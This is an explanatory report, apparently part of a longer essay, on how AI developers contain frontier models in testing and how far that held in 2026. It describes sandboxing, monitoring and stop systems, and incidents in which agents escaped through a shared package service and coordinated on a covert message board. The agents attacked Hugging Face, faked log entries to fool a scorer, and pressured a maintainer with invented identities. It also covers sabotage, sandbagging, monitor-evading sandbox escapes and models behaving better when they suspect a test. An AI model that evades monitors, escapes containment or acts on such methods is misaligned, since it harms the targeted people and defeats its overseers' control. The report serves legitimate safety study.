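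OpenAI has published more than other developers about how it contains models during training and testing. Most of what follows is the company's description of its own controls, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of how well the controls work.

### Isolating the machine and the network

OpenAI first isolates the machine that runs the model's code. According to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, the company's Linux systems put a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine. A container runs a program so that it can see only certain files and other programs. If a task involves one folder, the program gets access only to that folder. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system, and more software separates it from the physical server. A program that gets out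 of the container is still inside the virtual machine, so it does not yet control the server.

This arrangement protects the server better than it separates experiments from one another, because virtual machines on the same server share its hardware. When OpenAI tested this separation, agents in different virtual machines exchanged messages, although in most of these tests the researchers had given them part of the method. The company said it had fixed the problems and now monitors for such communication. Babcock and colleagues had anticipated this weakness and required isolation between tests.

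Outside the server, firewalls and similar controls limit which other machines a program can contact. OpenAI designed these so that breaking into one experiment, or one service that supports it, is not enough to reach the internet or the company's other networks. Sealing off the internal networks matters because a model could damage other experiments or the systems people use to supervise it without ever reaching the public internet.

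Engineers still need connections to an experiment to collect logs and measurements and to check the identity of whoever is running it. Each connection must carry the experiment's own traffic without giving the model a way to exploit it. OpenAI has removed some shared services that might have been vulnerable, so it has fewer connections to defend.

### A stored copy of the web

A model that practises searching on the live internet can affect real websites and the people who run them. OpenAI's post *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) describes an "offline world" that the company built to avoid this. OpenAI saves and indexes a large number of web pages, so that a model in training can search for a page, open it and practise using a browser without contacting the original site. The company uses this for RL training on all its frontier models. The precaution matters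 more in research than in a finished product, because a model in development may not have completed its safety training.

The stored web helps with another of the 2016 requirements, because testers can repeat a run on exactly the same pages. On the live internet, a page might change between runs, and testers couldn't be sure whether the model or the page had caused a difference in the results.

Saved pages are also a less faithful imitation of the world. They can't reply to a message or reject a form with an error unless someone has built a substitute for whatever used to respond. A model might behave well with saved pages and badly when its actions reach people who respond, so by Singh and colleagues' rule, good behaviour offline supports only a limited claim about behaviour online.

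The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has had to weigh realism against safety in its cybersecurity tests. It used to give agents internet access in some of them because a real attacker would have it. After agents used that access against real people and systems, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, began to monitor evaluations while they run, and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, which suggests that even a specialist government tester found this hard to do alone.

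### Credentials and weights

A credential, such as a password or an access key, proves a user's identity to a computer. An agent with a valid credential doesn't need to break into anything, and its activity may look like an employee's. Developers therefore give each program only the access its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. At OpenAI, the scope of a task determines which files, tools and services the model can use. Agents that are meant to work together can share particular resources, while everything else stays separate. The company has also cut back "standing privileges", the permissions an account keeps whether or not it needs them.

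Limits on credentials matter most after another layer of containment has failed. If an agent reaches a machine it was not supposed to access, the damage depends largely on what that machine is allowed to do. An agent can do much less harm with an account that can only read one set of results than with one that can start new training runs.

The weights need their own protection, but a developer can't just lock them away, because a model is only useful, even for research, while its weights are loaded on computers that people can reach. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says that this need for online access exposes models to attack and that malicious groups were already targeting them. Developers can use encryption to help protect against thieves and separate machines to help protect against an escaped model.

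### Monitoring

Isolation limits what a model can do, and monitoring is meant to detect anything it does that the isolation should have prevented. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployment and RL training of frontier models, and did not cover every run that used tools. Its August rules closed that gap for its most capable models.

The system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. These use little enough computation to run all the time, and they pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators then examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, stolen data, destruction and attempts to defeat the safeguards. They check the whole sequence because a long-running agent could do something harmful in small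 steps that each look innocent. OpenAI introduced such monitoring of full sequences, including written reasoning, for every use of Astra.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This is the right default because engineers don't need to prove that the model is dangerous before stopping it.

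The rule is still slow compared with how fast software acts. If the alert and the investigation each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for an hour after the system detected the first sign of trouble. That may be harmless if the other layers still contain the agent, but an agent that already has internet access can do a great deal in an hour.

In July and August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), the researchers found gaps that could have let hundreds of recent actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the gaps that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

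### The power to stop a run

An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors detected within minutes that an agent in training had reached the public internet, and a staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours before staff shut it down manually.

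In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping its research runs. The system, also called Control Room, tracks every job in which a model produces output for research, including training, evaluation and data processing. Once somebody decides to pause or stop a job, it halts the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. A fault in Control Room could therefore interrupt research that was going well.

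The 35 seconds start from the decision to stop, so they don't include the time people take to decide. For the clearest kind of violation, OpenAI doesn't want to wait for people. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job is supposed to stop automatically if the monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

Developers can stop a model more easily in the laboratory than after release. Large commercial models run in data centres around the world, on systems designed to survive the loss of any one part, and the developer may not control all of the machines. During research, the developer usually controls every machine and can keep a complete list of what is running. This is a practical reason to study a model early, while its developer can still switch it off everywhere.

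OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, divides the company's precautions into three stages. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes. For internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and for outside users it adds protection against misuse. So containment is strictest at the start, and OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour as it gives the model more access.

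### What the controls cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the company says the figure varies substantially between kinds of work. Inference means running a model, as distinct from adjusting its weights. RL training involves a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task before anyone can score the attempt. Monitoring would add a smaller percentage to the computing power used for the whole run, which also includes adjusting the weights.

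The isolation rules had a larger effect on what the company could run. After it moved Astra into more secure environments on 7 August, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

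These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI gave most of the processors other work during containment, so they didn't sit idle. But the figures don't measure how useful that work was. If Astra was the company's most important project, cutting its computing power by three-fifths was a serious loss. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

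Babcock and colleagues classified containment measures by how much they hinder development. A *light* measure takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. A *medium* one noticeably reduces performance or makes development harder, and a *heavy* one severely hinders the work. OpenAI's monitoring is a medium measure by this standard. Its new isolation rules were heavy for experiments that had to stay paused until engineers moved them to a more secure environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment experiments first, so the rules caused the least disruption to the work that contained study depends on.

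In 2016, Babcock and colleagues expected developers to adopt only light containment measures for the research of that time. They doubted that these would be enough for an AI that had been shown to improve itself. OpenAI has now accepted heavier measures, but only after an incident showed it needed them.

### Safety cases for training runs

Somebody has to decide whether these layers together are good enough for a particular run. Other industries make such decisions with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to explain why the precautions make this system safe enough in this setting, not just list them.

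OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that continuing any frontier RL run should require structured safety documentation. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI would like this documentation to develop into full safety cases eventually, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

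The proposal would bring training under closer formal scrutiny. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written earlier in 2026 with Californian and European law in mind, applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A safety case for training, by contrast, would have to be ready before the model was finished.

A simple case might rest on three claims: the model will probably stay in its sandbox, monitors will probably notice if it escapes, and staff can then stop it before it does serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sandbox fails in 1% of runs, the monitors miss 10% of escapes, and 10% of attempts to stop a run come too late. The developer then notices and stops 81% of escapes in time (0.9 × 0.9) and fails to control the other 19%. An uncontrolled escape therefore happens in 0.19% of runs (0.01 × 0.19), or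 about one in 500.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are unrelated. A model clever enough to get out of the sandbox may also be better than most at avoiding the monitors. If it always avoided them, monitoring would not reduce the risk, which would be one run in 100. The calculation also treats noticing and stopping as separate steps that must both succeed. September's incident showed that both are necessary, since better detectors would not have ended that run any sooner.

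Feakins and colleagues define a safety case as concerning a system in a given context. This makes safety cases difficult to use for training, because an RL run changes the system every day. An argument that was sound for the model at one point in training might not hold a month later. The developer would have to state how much more capable the model could become before the argument no longer applied, then stop training and write a new one when the model reached that point.

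Who judges the argument also matters. OpenAI's staff know the most about its systems, but they have an interest in continuing the run. An outside reviewer would be better placed to reject a weak argument, if the company disclosed enough to judge it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, help outside organisations take part, and consider using the cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation.

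OpenAI has started to gather one kind of evidence that such a case would need, by having AI agents attack its containment. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, and the models included an unreleased cybersecurity version of Astra and an internal frontier model. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents found gaps. OpenAI intends to include such tests in its safety arguments for future RL training and evaluations.

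The method is well suited to finding faults, and it will improve as the attacking models do. It is weaker as proof that the next training run is safe, because OpenAI can only attack its sandboxes with models it already has, and the next run is meant to produce a better one. Babcock and colleagues asked for a container that would hold a system more intelligent than anyone had anticipated, and no test with today's models can establish that a container would do so.

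## Has containment held?

In 2026, models from at least four developers got further out of their test environments than their testers intended. The largest case is the best documented, because OpenAI published a long technical account of it and let outside investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning.

### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym is a collection of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each, an agent receives software with a specified flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack. It proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models' skills were and what safeguards they would need. As is common in tests of dangerous skills, it switched off the filters that block such work in its products. It also left out the product's instructions to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky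 actions, and it let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can.

The agents had no direct connection to the internet, and agents with different tasks were not supposed to communicate. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared login to an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. One agent could leave something on that service for another to find.

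The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it. The research model did most of what followed.

The trouble started in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking others to upload a file it needed for its task. More agents found the notes and added their own, until they had a working message board. By 26 May, some agents had got online through the service, partly by using what others had posted.

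OpenAI's staff saw signs of this several times before they stopped it.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not escalate it, so the leaders who handled the July outage missed its significance |
| 27 June | Unusual scanning inside the research network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | Advised that the run need not stop |
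| 4–5 July | The package service crashed under the agents' traffic, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Closed the known routes, rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the service's credentials | Investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs |

On 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service started, agents got online again through a different flaw that nobody had known about. One of them also started a new message board.

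Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI tracing what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. One agent became an organiser and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results could help other agents.

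The agents did not need any of this to pass the test. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face largely as a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted clues about the scorer, since many were already convinced that their tasks had no solution.

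On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents used them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running commands on its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also took production credentials, a limited amount of private data and four private code repositories.

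Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that held back because nobody had authorised it to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. A few agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left.

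A large share of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI had still not noticed the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The alert of 19 July was about agents that had turned to OpenAI's internal research systems and gained administrator access to a group of servers there, not about the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

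### What made so many agents join

The test's difficulty was a major cause. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of them probably had no solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 22% of the tasks, so either the estimate is too high or the models had passed some of these tasks another way.

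Training had also rewarded the wrong habits. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied the program and received a high score. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also increased, probably because training models to cooperate through an official channel had taught them to look for other channels.

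This is the most troubling part of the incident for contained study. A leaky training environment can let an agent out, and if agents score well by getting around its limits, training also makes the next version of the model more inclined to test the limits of any container it is put in.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the agents tampered with the evidence. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained faked entries, in which the record showed one command but the computer had run another. All the fakes they found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. But they could not rule out having missed more skilful ones.

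Their investigation had other limits. It focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its repairs, so the account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They also had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some had misled them.

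### Other tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, involving six runs, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

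Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it realised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
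- An unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Six runs is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but how long they went unnoticed is less reassuring. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found it in late July. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by then had detected anything.

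Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model breached an unidentified company and altered its internal systems, as *The Information* first reported. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026), which traced it to internet access that Irregular had allowed by mistake. In The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, a spokesperson for Irregular says this was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed and denies that it involved a sandbox escape.

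Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the research firm Frontier Security saw Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypass a sandbox developed by AISI and reach information outside the test. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Model Kimi Escaped Its Cybersecurity Testing Environment, Researchers Say* adds that the sandbox was not properly configured. This case is the clearest example of a problem that developers cannot fix alone, because outsiders will test any model they can get, in sandboxes of varying quality.

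AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its own incident in July was not an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

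In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI contained it on 28 July, within about an hour of discovering it.

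### Faulty environments, or a limit that grows with capability?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar (2026) similarly sees the OpenAI case as more about containment than about a new kind of attacker. He thinks that security principles three decades old still decide the outcome. If this is right, developers can prevent most escapes by building test environments properly.

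OpenAI's findings support this view. After the incident, the company measured how readily its models compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. Its technical report calls such experiments preliminary, and "can fall" may refer to the best result rather than the usual one.

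A hundredfold reduction would still have been very valuable. If participation in July had fallen in proportion, seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700, and they might never have found each other. But one agent was enough to find the exposed credentials, so the reduction would not have ruled out a breach.

It is also unclear how much of the customer setup a test of dangerous skills can keep. Testers have to remove the filters, but they could keep an instruction to leave outside systems alone, and Anthropic thinks that clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The Hugging Face incident gives less reason to trust instructions, because the agents put enormous effort into getting around ExploitGym's rule that they use only the specified flaw.

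OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had by then improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the finding is weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident. Staff did get an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. They followed it to the message board and let the run continue. Better detection would not have corrected that misjudgment. OpenAI's new rule of pausing a run when in doubt addresses it more directly.

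The company also calls the incident an outlier, caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. AISI's experience makes that combination look less unusual. Within two weeks of the Hugging Face breach, AISI's agents were also persisting at a very hard task and leaving messages for one another. Faulty instructions sometimes made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. Most of those agents ran on a different company's model.

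The opposing view is that containment becomes harder as models improve, so repairing today's faults only helps for a while. The July agents are the best evidence for this view. They broke through using flaws that the service's own maker had not known about, and after OpenAI closed one route, they soon found another. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal opinion, the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

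*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, severely criticizes OpenAI's security team. In his account, the team did nothing about the message board in May, acted only when the service crashed, and then rebuilt it without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. Ordinary care would have prevented these failures.

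But Green also thinks the known incidents may be only a small part of the total. Outside investigators were still finding traces of agents on public websites in September, and agents were still getting out. Willison (2026) quotes an Australian parliamentary report that mentions another OpenAI case, the "Medicare breach", after which the company added monitoring so that staff could intervene immediately.

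OpenAI's incident of 20 September, when an agent got online and staff took hours to stop it, comes closest to a test of the two views. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its isolation beforehand, and afterwards it paused further RL on its latest internal model. If neglected maintenance alone had caused the July breach, the August repairs should have made a repeat unlikely. But detection had become much faster. The monitors caught the agent within minutes, whereas in July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for two days and OpenAI learned of it a week after they left.

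The other cases are weaker evidence on whether a strong container can hold a strong model, because the containers were open or badly configured from the start. They show that a given mistake becomes more dangerous as models improve. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes that it was too slow to revisit that decision. A weaker model with the same access would have been much less able to invent a set of false identities and argue with a maintainer. So the faults can be old and familiar, as McKerchar says, even if the pessimists are right about the trend. Developers will have to make fewer mistakes with each new model to keep the risk from rising.

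This is also why "misconfiguration" is a poor excuse. In a US Senate letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such errors unacceptable when the stakes are this high. It warned that a more capable model could use the same gaps to compromise infrastructure or financial systems, and asked for federal standards on testing and containment.

### Is perfect containment mathematically impossible?

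Long before these incidents, some researchers believed that containment would fail. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and he describes confinement, off-switches and tripwires as temporary measures at best. He had helped draw up the requirements for a container four years earlier. But he deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully check and control a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses.

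*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, considers a containment program that examines all other programs before they run and blocks those that would harm people. The paper proves that identifying harmful programs is undecidable, meaning that no such containment program can always be right.

The proof depends on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing showed that no program can correctly predict which will happen in every case. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code. The program could then run forever if the predictor predicts that it will finish, and stop if the predictor predicts that it will run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

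Alfonseca and colleagues extended this to harm. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker. For any harmless calculation, they could write a program that runs the calculation and, if it ever finishes, does something harmful. This program causes harm exactly when the calculation finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether the calculation finishes. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every calculation, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

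The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that works for *every* possible program. A developer needs to check only one model in one container, and it is often possible to prove things about a particular program. Nobody can yet do this for the behaviour of a large AI model because such models are too large and obscure, but Turing's theorem does not imply that this obstacle will always remain.

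The proof also requires the checker to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A developer can accept a checker that wrongly blocks some harmless programs. If it blocks whatever it can't prove safe, it will never let a harmful program through, but it will also stop a lot of useful work. The developer then has to decide how much useful work it is willing to lose, because mathematics alone can't determine that.

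Most importantly, a sandbox works by removing the means to do harm, so it does not have to predict what a program will do. The program in the proof is dangerous only if it has a way to do harm when its calculation ends. On a computer that has no connection to anything and somebody will switch off in an hour, it may finish the calculation and still be unable to hurt anyone.

A model can affect the outside world without breaking through any barrier if people use its output, for example when an engineer copies its code onto another machine or a tester believes what it writes. Someone then has to judge whether the output is safe, and no method will judge every possible output correctly. Developers can still check particular outputs, limit what they use them for and accept a known rate of error, as people do with software written by strangers.

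The failures of 2026 can all be explained without Turing's theorem. At OpenAI, agents shared a login to a service with an internet connection, and staff who found the message board let the run continue. At Anthropic and Meta, nobody had checked that the test environment was offline. The theorem would still be true if all these containers had held, so developers cannot use it to estimate how likely the next one is to fail.

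## What can tests in containment show, and what appears only in use?

Even perfect containment is worthwhile only if the developer can learn something from the tests inside it about how the model will behave outside. Testers want to know what a model can do at its best, what it tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave, and whether its safeguards hold when people try to get around them.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

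To measure ability, testers switch off the model's refusals, give it tools and time, and try many prompts. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches. Testers can compare the new model with an older one they already consider safe. They can check whether the model has a particular skill whose absence holds amateurs back, such as the laboratory technique needed to make a biological weapon. Or they can have people act out a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and compare how far they get.

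Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, included an exercise of this more realistic kind, in which participants had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model's help. One problem concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision and asks what score would have changed it. He doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

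Passing such a test proves that the model has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused or deliberately done worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. The tools may also have hindered the work, as they did for some teams in Anthropic's exercise. Ability tests therefore show the least a model can do, and the developer has to guess how much more it could do with better tools or prompts.

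In a test of tendency, the model has an opportunity to misbehave but is not asked to. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). In later tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

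Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this happened in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The difference between the two Mythos models is too large to be an accident, and it suggests that Anthropic had fixed much of what was wrong with Mythos 5. The 3.1% figure is less informative as a forecast of behavior in use. It could be too high, because a real sandbox should offer fewer ways out, or too low, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test.

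AISI got a much higher figure for the same model in a different test, which told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models succeeded in less than 15% of their attempts.

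The two results are compatible because Anthropic measured how often the model reached outside a sandbox when nobody had told it to, while AISI measured how well it could escape when told to try. Together they describe a model that seldom misbehaves but would be fairly hard to catch if it did. A developer who looked only at the 3.1% might relax the monitoring. That would be a mistake, because that figure depends on the model's inclinations, which the next round of training could change.

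AISI's specialists test safeguards by playing the attacker and looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The extra time is useful against a casual attacker, but it would hardly matter to a criminal group that can spend a month finding a jailbreak and then share it.

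### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave well in a test because it suspects it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. In another AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still act as it would anywhere else. So the 96% shows that the problem is common, but not how much it distorts the results. To measure the distortion, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes too.

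In 2025, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to remove or insert signs that the models knew they were being tested. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, a digest of research papers, reports that removing these signs raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness of being tested therefore made these models behave better, though it was far from the only thing restraining them. Training meant to make the models less deceptive also made them mention tests more often, so some of its apparent success may have come from better recognition of tests.

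Nobody outside Anthropic can make the same calculation for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews what the company published. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for awareness inside the model as well as in its writing. It found awareness connected to a definite choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But it did not report whether these choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

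The complaint is fair, because how much of the improvement is real depends on how much awareness lowered the rate of misbehaviour. If awareness halved the rate in the weakened sandbox, roughly as it did for covert actions in the 2025 experiment, the rate without it would be about 6%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. If awareness reduced the rate tenfold, most of the apparent improvement would disappear.

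Some testers have declined to draw a conclusion. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, partly because the model was so aware of being tested.

A model can also suspect a test when there isn't one. During AISI's incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people after reasoning that they were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated people and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets weren't real. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

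Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should take bad behaviour seriously even when the model thought it was in a simulation. They are right, because a model that behaves badly whenever it believes nothing is at stake will sometimes wrongly believe this in real use and behave badly there too. Testers do have good reason, though, to discount good behaviour when the model suspects a test.

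Testers can make their tests more convincing. UK AISI, for example, built a tool on the open-source testing program Petri to imitate a realistic deployment. Testers can also read the model's reasoning to see whether it has noticed the test, but this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes, without any written working. A model that can do this could easily recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

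OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' reasoning to become even harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning. In its sandbox test, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### What isolation leaves out

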